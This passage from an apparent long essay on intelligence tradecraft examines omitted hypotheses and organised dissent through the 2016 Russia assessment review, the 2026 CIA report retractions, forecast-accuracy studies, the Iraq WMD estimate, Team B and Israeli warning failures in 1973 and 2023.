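Reviewers can agree on a paper's faults while other people disagree about what those faults mean. In May 2025 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered his analysts to review the most highly classified version of the December 2016 assessment of Russian interference in that year's US election. Ratcliffe had criticised the Russia investigation while he was a member of Congress, according to an Associated Press report in Stars and Stripes (2025).

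The US intelligence community's assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election attributed three goals to Vladimir Putin's influence campaign: undermining faith in American democracy, denigrating Hillary Clinton and helping Donald Trump win. The judgement that Putin "aspired" to help Trump was the most disputed. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) found that this judgement rested mainly on a single report and did not merit the high confidence that the CIA and FBI gave it. The National Security Agency had moderate confidence in the judgement, which was closer to the analytic standards in Directive 203, according to the review.

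Most relevant here, the reviewers found that the assessment did not identify or explore an alternative, although the National Security Agency had mentioned "the possibility for an alternative judgment" as one reason for its caution. They also found that it cited part of a credible report to support the first two goals but left out a part that conflicted with the third. The omitted part, along with a small body of other credible reporting, suggested that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. That hypothesis was plausible and the analysts had evidence for it, so it was an omitted hypothesis in the sense used here.

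The same assessment did well by most other standards. It cited 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources, stated its confidence levels and identified gaps in the intelligence. The reviewers thought it was more rigorous in these respects than most assessments and called it defensible overall. Somebody grading only the finished text would have seen most of those strengths but could not have spotted the missing passage. The reviewers could find it because they had access to the underlying reporting.

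The reviewers attributed the lack of alternatives partly to haste. The CIA's main authors had less than a week to write the draft, and the other agencies had less than two days to agree on it. Many participants saw the most sensitive reporting only at or just before the only in-person meeting. Agency heads were unusually involved, and they kept the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau out of the process altogether. The National Intelligence Council official responsible for Russia told the reviewers that more time would have allowed a fuller look at alternative scenarios and contrary evidence.

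Both sides claimed the review supported them. According to The Japan Times, Ratcliffe posted that Obama-era officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals", without mentioning that the review backed the assessment overall. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Memo on DNI and HPSCI report* cited the review as further confirmation that the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia, had played no role in the assessment's conclusions.

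The review doesn't fully support either version. The officers who drafted the assessment consistently told the reviewers that they had felt no pressure to reach particular conclusions. But the reviewers also objected that agency heads had referred to the dossier in the main text as support for the disputed judgement, which lent the dossier credibility despite a disclaimer that nobody had used it to reach the conclusions.

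### The nineteen reports of 2026

On 20 February 2026, Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 CIA products from the previous decade. The CIA (2026) said they had failed to meet tradecraft standards or to be independent of political consideration. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of presidential appointees, had picked them from hundreds of reports. Michael Ellis, the deputy director who later announced the AI coworkers, led an internal review that agreed with the board. The agency withdrew 17 and recalled two for revision, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in The Independent's *Trump's CIA pulls 19 intelligence reports*.

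The CIA released redacted versions of three of the reports, on women's role in white extremist recruitment (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020). A senior CIA official, speaking anonymously, said the reports covered topics inappropriate for the agency and sometimes relied on biased sources. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision and said he had been sending back such reports for years because they contained no intelligence.

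Critics saw a political motive. In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), published by his office, Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that a politically appointed board seemed to be dictating which analysis was acceptable. Board member Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman, had commissioned a separate review of the 2016 Russia assessment while chairing the House Intelligence Committee. In *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, published in The Contrarian, Brian O'Neill, who used to review the President's Daily Brief, found that the three released reports made clear judgements, cited reporting and did not advocate policy. He argued that the retractions would teach analysts which conclusions bring punishment.

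*Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) defends the 2021 report on extremism by citing later events. The report described women taking on newer roles in propaganda and recruitment, and in 2025 a US court sentenced Dallas Humber, who had played such a role in the Terrorgram Collective, to 30 years in prison. This is good evidence that the subject mattered, but weaker evidence that the report met the standards in 2021, because a badly sourced report can turn out to be right.

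The critics have the better argument about the three published reports, because the CIA's statement identified no specific failing in any of them. The official's complaint about the reports' topics has little to do with tradecraft, though a service may reasonably decide that a subject is a poor use of its analysts' time. Outsiders can't judge the other 16. The dates of the released reports don't settle the motive, because the reports come from the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations.

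Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst, accepts in *What They Want to Hear* that the 2016 assessment had real problems but argues that leaders can use Directive 203 as a pretext. Curlee proposes that Congress require a written rationale for every recall, send it to the intelligence committees and preserve any dissents. Reviewers could then see which standard a paper had supposedly broken and check the claim against the text.

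The dispute could also lead analysts who fear a recall to leave certain explanations out of later papers, and grading the finished papers would not reveal the omission. In July 2026, Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* reported a survey in which CIA analysts worried that political influence was compromising objectivity, although worry alone doesn't show that their papers have changed.

### How often forecasts prove right

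Some of these arguments would be easier to settle if services knew whether papers that meet the standards are more accurate. Marcoci and colleagues point out that Directive 203 rests on the assumption that they are, and that nobody had properly tested it. Reviewers can check probabilities over hundreds of forecasts, although many intelligence officers have shared Heuer's doubt that anyone can mark a probability right or wrong. Events given a 70 per cent chance should happen about 70 per cent of the time.

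In 2014, Mandel and Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Their main fault was the underconfidence described earlier, which was greater on questions that mattered more to policy. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one country's analysts.

The main evidence for the United States is a 2018 comparison by Stastny and Lehner, which is the basis for the earlier claim that a classified prediction market was substantially more accurate than ordinary analysis. They drew 99 questions from finished intelligence reports and put them to the market. The reports seldom gave numerical probabilities, so five analysts who had not written them read each one and estimated the probability it implied. The five also recorded their own forecasts before reading.

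In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*, Mandel (2019) reanalysed the results using Brier scores. A Brier score is based on the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| The five readers' own forecasts, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| The readers' estimates of what the report implied | 0.252 |
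| The readers' own forecasts, after reading the report and considering newer information | 0.150 |

The market was clearly more accurate than the five readers' estimates of what the reports implied, but no more accurate than the readers forecasting alone. The readers' updated forecasts were slightly better than the market's, though that difference could be due to chance. Their estimates of what the reports implied correlated strongly with their own opinions, at 0.52. Mandel concludes that the study largely compared the market with five outside analysts, and that turning a long report into a single percentage probably added error that was not in the report itself.

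The two groups of forecasters also worked under different conditions. Market traders choose their questions and can update whenever they like, while analysts usually have to answer the question a policymaker asks, by the policymaker's deadline. Mandel suggests giving both groups the same questions and having the analysts state their own probabilities. Until somebody does this, it will be unclear whether the market or ordinary analysis is more accurate.

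Even a fair comparison of analysts and traders would miss most omissions. Stastny and Lehner took their questions from judgements already in the reports, so they were unlikely to ask about an outcome that no analyst had considered. In the border case, analysts and traders could all correctly forecast that the country would not invade before winter, and none would lose points for failing to think of a coup.

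## Post-mortems of the Iraq weapons estimate

Post-mortems can reveal omissions that forecast scores miss, because investigators often start out knowing the true explanation and can look for it in the old papers. The best-documented case is the US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no attempt to revive the nuclear programme.

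Three inquiries examined the error. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the estimate with the reporting behind it. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, covered Iraq in the *Case Study* chapter of its 2005 report. In Britain, Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a review that reported in July 2004.

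### The explanation nobody examined

The estimate dealt with how large and advanced Iraq's weapons programmes were. In earlier papers, analysts had asked how Saddam Hussein would try to escape United Nations sanctions. They considered small concessions, stonewalling the weapons inspectors and open confrontation, but never the possibility that he had given up the weapons. A 1993 estimate listed as an assumption that he would not fully comply with UN resolutions. Nobody seems to have asked how that assumption could be false, as a key assumptions check requires.

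The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam had ordered the destruction of his undeclared weapons in 1991, when inspections proved more thorough than he had expected. He kept this secret and left little documentation. He wanted sanctions lifted, but he also wanted Iran and other rivals to think he was still armed, so he went on obstructing inspectors even when he had nothing incriminating to hide. His senior commanders were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that the weapons were gone.

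The WMD Commission found that in twelve years the intelligence agencies did not produce a single paper on the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons. The senior intelligence officer for the region said it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as a red-team exercise.

The hypothesis that Iraq was bluffing had some support at the time. Iraq repeatedly said it had disarmed, and after 1996 inspectors found no conclusive evidence that it hadn't. Several human sources also said it had disarmed. One added that Iraq would never admit to having no weapons, because that would be tantamount to suicide in the Middle East. This was close to the true explanation, so the bluff was a hypothesis analysts could have considered but left out, even though only six or seven Iraqi officials probably knew enough to confirm it.

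### How finding nothing became evidence of hiding

Analysts had reason to expect concealment and were determined not to be fooled again. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme, which it had lied about, was far larger than any intelligence service had estimated.

A CIA memorandum on Iraq's supposed mobile germ-weapon plants said that years of fruitless UN searches "indicate they are well hidden". When inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no weapons work at a vaccine institute named in the estimate, analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the instructions to intelligence collectors were based on the assumption that Iraq had the weapons, and covered only where they were and how many Iraq was making. Analysts and collectors tended to assume that sources who denied the programmes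 were lying or ignorant.

Good concealment makes a failed search weaker evidence of disarmament, but it cannot make the failure evidence of weapons. Suppose a search has a 20 per cent chance of finding weapons if they exist. Five independent searches that find nothing would lower the probability of weapons from 90 per cent to about 75 per cent (odds of 9 to 1 become 9 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 2.9 to 1). If Iraq could defeat every search with the same trick, the searches would not be independent and the probability would fall less, but it would not rise.

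Heuer's advice to keep deception among the hypotheses even without evidence for it would have helped little here, because analysts already believed Iraq was hiding weapons. They needed to consider the opposite deception, in which a ruler pretends to have weapons he lacks.

### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were rotors for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts, thought they were more likely to be bodies for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) persuaded most other agencies that the tubes were compelling evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

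| Evidence | How the CIA and DIA read it | What they missed or discounted |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes could work in a centrifuge | Iraq meant them for centrifuges | They would have needed substantial changes |
| The alloy was unusually strong | This suggested nuclear use | Fourteen countries had used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared its own such use in 1996 |
| Iraq demanded very precise manufacturing | Rockets did not need such precision | The army's rocket analysts did not know what precision Iraq's rockets required |
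| Iraq paid up to $17.50 a tube | The high price showed a high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |
| Iraq said the tubes were for rockets | This was a cover story | They had exactly the dimensions of the rockets Iraq had declared |

Much of the argument concerned whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. Even if they could, that was weak evidence that they were meant for one, because tubes made for rockets might also work in a centrifuge. The tubes' exact match with Iraq's existing rockets was much better evidence that they were for rockets, since the match would be an odd coincidence if they were for centrifuges. The WMD Commission concluded that the key facts were known or knowable and that an even-handed reading would have favoured rockets.

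In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, saying it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. It also tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department's experts. A CIA analyst told Senate Intelligence Committee staff, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

Both explanations were therefore available to the CIA, but it weighed them unfairly, which is confirmation bias. The experiments on ACH give little reason to think filling in a matrix would have changed these analysts' minds.

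The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau recorded dissents on the tubes in the estimate. The dissents had little effect, partly because the Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The department based that view on other purchases and on reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Other agencies gave those reports little weight, and they turned out to rest partly on forged documents. The department's analyst later conceded that it had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding. The CIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding without the tubes. The phrase "most agencies" hid the fact that the CIA and the Energy Department agreed for incompatible reasons.

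Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the nuclear conclusion, though it allowed for a limited effort. The CIA's director told the Senate committee that he had not known of the dispute over the tubes until the agencies drafted the estimate, though it had begun in the spring of 2001. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), when senior officials first described the tubes in public in September 2002, they spoke as if nobody disagreed.

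### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile plants. That service passed almost 100 of his reports to the DIA between January 2000 and September 2001 but would not let Americans question him. The DIA's collectors did not try to check his reliability and considered that the analysts' job. The analysts found him credible because his accounts were detailed and technically sound.

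In December 2000 the agencies wrote that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2002 they had "high confidence" that it had biological weapons, largely because of Curveball. The estimate attributed its claims about mobile plants to multiple sources, but the three sources other than Curveball had supplied only one report each. The DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report.

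There were warnings about Curveball too. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the vehicles took, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. In April 2002 a second foreign service, which still believed much of his reporting, told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling him said he might be a fabricator.

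In December 2002, a CIA division chief's subordinate argued at a heated meeting that the agency should not rely on the source known as Curveball. The agency's biological weapons analyst defended Curveball and prevailed. Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003, and the CIA withdrew the reporting in May 2004.

Curveball's reports of mobile plants were false, but they were easier to accept because analysts were not considering whether Iraq had disarmed. Mobile plants also explained why inspectors had found nothing. If analysts had considered disarmament, the reports would have been some of the main evidence against it, and analysts would have had more reason to test them.

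### How the caveats disappeared

Both American inquiries use the term "layering" for building one judgement on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first. The estimate's account of chemical weapons is an example. Analysts took the presence of a certain type of tanker truck at ammunition depots as a sign of chemical weapons. From this they inferred that Iraq was moving chemical munitions, and then that it had resumed production and added much of a possible 500-tonne stockpile within the past year.

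If three such inferences each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, given that the one before is right, the chance that all three are right is 34 per cent. A later review of the images found that the activity was probably ordinary maintenance and supply work. The agencies had also more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites, and analysts who did not know this mistook some of the extra pictures for extra activity.

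Analysts' confidence about one kind of weapon also affected their confidence about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little chemical programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons reversed this shift, because the analysts thought a country hiding a biological programme would probably hide a chemical one too. The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" may encourage this kind of reasoning. In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, Butler said the term caused so much confusion that his committee had tried to name each type of weapon instead.

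### Which checks the agencies used

Analysts could have used red teams, devil's advocacy or competitive analysis in 2002 to question whether Iraq had active weapons programmes, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that anyone did. The CIA trained new analysts to challenge assumptions, but the committee thought this was the first lesson they neglected.

The agencies also skipped some routine checks. They wrote the estimate in under three weeks, although such papers typically take three to six months. They also did not send it to the usual outside readers. The vice chairman of the council that produced it said outside readers would only have been an "amen chorus". The WMD Commission concluded that the deadline made no substantial difference to the judgements, which is plausible because most of the assumptions behind them were years old.

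They did use one check, coordination, in which each agency comments on the draft and can record a dissent. It brought out some better judgements, including the dissents on the tubes and the Air Force's objection that Iraq's small drones were more likely to have missions other than delivering biological agents. But no recorded dissent proposed that Iraq had disarmed. The CIA also hired contractors to study the tubes, but the contractors saw only the information the CIA gave them and finished in one day. The Senate committee called this an example of "collective rationalization".

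Butler's review found similar weaknesses in Britain. According to the Arms Control Association, it criticised over-reliance on questionable human sources. It also found that the government's public September 2002 dossier went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence and may have made it sound firmer than it was, PBS (2004) reported. Butler thought analysts had overreacted to their earlier underestimates, so worst-case judgements lost their caveats and became accepted wisdom. Britain's later Iraq Inquiry saw benefits in keeping the assessment of intelligence separate from arguing for a policy.

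BASIC (2018), a paper from a British-American security think tank, notes that both Butler and the Senate committee identified "group think", the tendency of group members to conform to what they believe is the consensus. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, thought the term fitted badly because the psychologist Irving Janis had developed it to describe small, close-knit groups. The analysts who believed Iraq had the weapons worked in many agencies and several countries.

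### Whether alternative analysis would have prevented the error

In a 2006 critique of the inquiries, Jervis agreed that analysts had failed to test alternative explanations of Saddam's behaviour and had ignored the significance of missing evidence. But he disputed that better methods would have led them to the truth. Saddam had used chemical weapons and hidden whole programmes. He was enduring ruinous sanctions, and later risked an invasion, when he could apparently have avoided both by showing that he had disarmed. Hidden weapons were the most plausible explanation of this behaviour. Jervis argued that more careful analysts would still have thought Iraq was probably armed, but with less confidence.

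A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose Iraq has obstructed inspectors, a round of searches has found nothing, and an analyst is considering three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of obstruction and empty searches | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed and hiding it | 0.80 | 0.45 | 79% |
| Disarmed and open about it | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Disarmed but bluffing | 0.10 | 0.90 | 20% |

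If the bluff is left off the list and the other two priors are scaled up to total 1, the probability that Iraq was armed is 99 per cent. Including the bluff lowers it to 79 per cent. In the terms of today's Directive 203, the judgement would weaken from "almost certain" to "likely". Under these assumptions, the bluff would become the leading explanation only if its prior were above 30 per cent, and hardly anyone in 2002 would have put it that high.

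The WMD Commission largely agrees with Jervis on this point. It concedes that more imaginative analysis would probably not have led to the right conclusion, but says such analysis would at least have warned policymakers of the range of possibilities.

Even so, lower confidence could have mattered. Senators had asked for the estimate to inform their debate on authorising war, and nobody knows how they would have voted if it had been less certain. Jervis's argument is also less convincing for the tubes, because the analysts could have looked up the relevant facts.

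It is also weaker after October 2002. Suppose inspectors search a second time, with an even chance of finding weapons if Iraq has them, and again find nothing. The analyst who has listed the bluff will lower the probability that Iraq is armed from 79 per cent to 65, while the analyst who left it out will go only from 99 to 97. An incomplete list can therefore keep analysts from learning much from new evidence. Inspectors were supplying such evidence in late 2002 and early 2003, including a finding that the tubes fitted Iraq's rocket programme.

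It is also unclear what a red team would have argued. Analysts had underestimated Iraq in 1991, and critics had just blamed them for failing to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001. An officer told to challenge the prevailing view might well have claimed that Iraq's weapons programmes were even larger. The commission recommended formal contrarian groups but warned that they must do more than take a harder line. Services with permanent dissent units have still suffered serious surprises. Alternative analysis would have been worth doing, but it might not have prevented the error.

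Political pressure is a rival explanation, and more imaginative analysis would not have removed it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says that the sharp change between earlier assessments and the 2002 estimate suggests undue influence but does not prove it. Neither American inquiry found evidence that such pressure had changed the judgements. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission's own report describes two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball. That is good evidence that expressing doubts could harm an analyst's career at the agency, though it does not show that politicians were responsible. Jervis pointed out that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had weapons.

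### Hindsight and the missing successes

Investigators who know the outcome find it hard to judge what analysts could have seen. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who learn an outcome think it was more predictable than people who don't, even when he told them to ignore it. The Senate committee's staff tried to set aside post-war discoveries until they had analysed the pre-war material. This was sensible, but Fischhoff's result suggests it would not have removed the bias. For example, the source who explained why Iraq would not admit to having disarmed seems perceptive now, but in 2002 he was one of many sources, and several of the others were wrong.

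Inquiries also depend on what witnesses remember or choose to say. The CIA division chief said he had warned the agency's deputy director about Curveball before Powell's speech, but the deputy director remembered no such meeting. There is stronger evidence of the subordinate's doubts because she put them in an email in December 2002.

The inquiries' agreement with one another is weaker confirmation than it looks, since the WMD Commission drew on both the Senate and Butler reports.

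Governments usually order inquiries into failures, so investigators seldom learn whether analysts worked the same way when they were right. Suppose a service writes 100 estimates, of which 10 are wrong, and 9 of those 10 had no devil's advocate. An inquiry into the failures might blame the lack of one. But if 80 of the 90 correct estimates had no devil's advocate either, the error rate is nearly the same without one (about 10 per cent) as with one (about 9 per cent).

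In the Iraq estimate, analysts correctly judged that Iraq was developing missiles that exceeded UN range limits, though they got many details wrong. They made this judgement under the same deadline and with the same distrust of Saddam as their mistaken ones, which suggests that the quality of the evidence also mattered. The WMD Commission's full report also has a chapter on Libya, but a few cases picked for their importance cannot establish how often a particular habit leads to error. Measuring that would require sampling estimates before knowing which were right, recording the checks analysts had used on each, and waiting for the outcomes.

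## Organised dissent in practice: Team B in 1976 and Israel from 1973 to 2023

No red team or devil's advocate challenged the Iraq estimate, so this section uses two other cases to examine how effective organised dissent is. In 1976 the CIA let outside teams reinterpret the evidence behind its estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. After a surprise attack in 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a permanent unit to argue against the service's assessments, and that unit was still operating when Hamas attacked in October 2023.

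### How the CIA chose Team B

Every year the US intelligence agencies wrote a joint estimate of Soviet nuclear forces and their purpose. By the mid-1970s critics had good reason to distrust it. In 1964 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. They had also assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. These figures come from the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter by Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on such estimates and later helped negotiate arms limits with Moscow.

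The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the forerunner of the board that picked out nineteen CIA reports in 2026, thought the estimates were still too reassuring. In August 1975 it proposed that outsiders examine the same data. CIA director William Colby resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed the next year. The exercise had three outside teams, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). Two studied technical questions, and the third, which most people mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives.

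Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the team on Soviet strategic objectives. In the introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the members write that they were chosen because they took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, recalled asking CIA officials whether they wanted judges or advocates. They told him that if he disagreed with the official estimate, he should make as strong a case as he could. He chose most of the members, with the CIA's approval. The team included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

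Team B received the same intelligence as the analysts who wrote the official estimate, who became known as Team A. Team B had twelve weeks to read the material and write a report, and its members admitted that the report suffered from haste.

### What Team B concluded and what proved wrong

Team B mainly accused the official analysts of mirror imaging, which meant assuming that Soviet leaders shared the general American view of nuclear war as mutual suicide. Team B believed that Soviet leaders wanted nuclear superiority, thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might pose their greatest near-term threat between 1980 and 1983.

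Team B's complaint had some merit. The CIA's review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but the central complaint "close to the mark", because analysts put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. Garthoff's chapter for the CIA shows that Team B's specific claims had much less merit.

| What Team B expected or feared | What happened |
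|---|---|
| About 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | The Soviet Union had 235 |
| Continued progress on the SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile | It deployed none |
| Conversion of medium-range SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | It converted none |
| A mobile defence system against missiles | It did not field one |
| No economic limit on the growth of nuclear forces | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years |

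Garthoff concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that its specific corrections always made the threat look bigger. That is a little harsh on Team B's criticism about the SS-20 missile. The intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviets could convert the missile, yet Team B found no discussion of this in the estimates. The team was right to raise the omitted hypothesis, even though the conversion never happened.

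Team B's reasoning about submarines was worse. The official analysts thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to be able to find American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B pointed to heavy Soviet spending on research into new ways of detecting them and found the lack of a working system "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that nobody had noticed. Failed research would explain the lack of any known system at least as well. CIA analysts made the same mistake about Iraq when they took fruitless searches as a sign that weapons were well hidden.

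### The case for Team B

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence supported the idea of outside review but found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the result on Soviet objectives. It thought the technical teams had been more useful, with a real exchange of views between the two sides. Technical questions are easier to settle with evidence, so the choice of members may not fully explain the difference.

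Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that its purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had misled their readers, so it was reasonable to choose critics. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 would have needed people who had doubted the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without asking which team was right.

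Pipes made the same objection to his critics in the press, who he thought cared only about his team's motives. He also claimed that Team A had rewritten its draft to agree with Team B, that later estimates were much better, and that studies under President Carter had confirmed his team's conclusions. Howard Stoertz, who had led Team A, answered in a letter printed with Pipes's reply. Stoertz agreed that the estimates had improved and gave the outside teams some credit. But he said the agencies had been growing more worried for years because of new evidence, and had not simply adopted Team B's views.

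Garthoff, writing after the records had become largely public, found that Team B had little direct effect on the estimates. It had more effect on public debate. Pavel Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), describes Team B's report as a prominent statement of the view that Moscow was seeking the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike. Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified persist in American assessments.

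Pipes and Wallop were right that accuracy matters most, but by that test Team B did poorly on the claims that could be checked. Its claim about Soviet intentions is harder to test. Garthoff knew of no evidence that Soviet leaders ever thought they could win a nuclear war, though he accepted that intelligence could not fully settle the question.

### What a second team's conclusion is worth

Choosing people for their views makes their conclusion less informative. Suppose a team of known pessimists would write an alarming report 95 per cent of the time if the Soviet Union were seeking superiority, and 85 per cent of the time if it were not. A reader who had thought the two equally likely should, after an alarming report, put the chance that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority at only 53 per cent. If a mixed panel would write such a report 70 per cent of the time in the first case and 30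 per cent in the second, the same reader should put the chance at 70 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a reader of Team B had to ignore its verdict and judge its arguments one by one.

The debate between the teams made this harder. When they met on 5 November 1976, the CIA sent junior analysts to face generals, professors and former senior officials. Pipes recalled that one question left Team A's lead speaker sitting with his mouth open, unable to reply. An audience watching such an exchange learns more about the speakers' rank and confidence than about Soviet missiles.

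Team B also added little to the list of explanations. The three military services had already dissented in the 1974 estimate, arguing that Soviet leaders foresaw a decisive shift in their favour. Pipes himself wrote that "miniature Team B's" had long existed inside the agencies. His team gave an existing minority view a much stronger advocate, which may be worth doing but is different from finding a missing hypothesis.

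No third team developed the argument that a weak economy would limit the Soviet build-up, although the official analysts had suggested it and Team B had argued against it at length. The Senate committee noticed that both sides had written almost entirely about the arms race and paid little attention to the rest of the world. Garthoff thought the government had needed "a more imaginative and far-seeing 'Team C'". Analysts in 1976 could not have been expected to foresee Mikhail Gorbachev, but they could have examined the Soviet economy.

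### Israel's assumption in 1973 and the reforms that followed

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli analysts had seen the armies gathering, but they shared an assumption that Israelis later called "the conception". According to Wagner (2024), in *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023*, they reasoned that if Egypt attacked, it would try to regain all the territory it had lost in 1967, and that because it lacked the means to do so, it would not attack. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise was false. President Anwar Sadat planned a limited war, in which his army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land to force negotiations.

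In the first days of October 1973, Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence branch of Israel's Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that Egypt's military exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior did not pass them on.

A state inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended in 1974 that the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, and several of his officers lose their posts. It also wanted other bodies to assess intelligence, including the Foreign Ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, so that the government would no longer depend on the army's view alone. Israel adopted such proposals only in part. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, blames institutional resistance and politicians' lack of resolve for the limited results of this and later reviews.

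Military intelligence also set up a review unit, often called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its slogan was "Freedom of opinion, discipline in action", according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*.

### The warnings before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the border and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Israeli intelligence had again relied on an assumption about what its enemy wanted. Most senior officials thought Hamas would rather improve Gaza's economy and strengthen its own rule than risk destruction in a war. Hamas had encouraged this belief by responding timidly when Israel fought a smaller Gaza group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in the two years before the attack.

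The head of the review unit disagreed. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and because the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. He put this in writing on 21 and 26 September, and presented it at an annual assessment meeting on 26 September and at a weekly discussion before the head of military intelligence the next day. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* attributes these details to a letter he wrote that December, which Channel 12 obtained. He wrote that his two notes had gone to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. They may not have read the notes, but the head of military intelligence evidently had a chance to hear the argument in person.

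As reported, the argument covered why Hamas would want a fight and roughly when. It did not cover how Hamas would fight, but other people had evidence of that. Israeli intelligence held a Hamas plan for attacks on border posts and civilian communities, which it nicknamed "Walls of Jericho". V., a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, noticed that Hamas drills matched the plan. In Wagner's account, a veteran analyst in the unit concluded that it was "a plan to start a war". The division guarding Gaza considered it an aspiration beyond Hamas's abilities. All Israel News reports that the division's senior intelligence officer dismissed a detailed warning from a non-commissioned officer as "completely imaginary", possibly in the same exchange.

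The women soldiers who watched the border through cameras saw Hamas practising with drones and paragliders and rehearsing attacks on tanks. They reported it for months. They later told the newspaper Haaretz that senior officers ignored them partly because of their sex and low rank.

Shin Bet, the domestic security service, also had a lead. Channel 12 reported that a source in Gaza had supplied the date of the attack about two months ahead, but the service considered the source too new to trust and the information "not meaningful". That judgement may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, because an untested source who names a date is often wrong.

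### Why the assessment did not change

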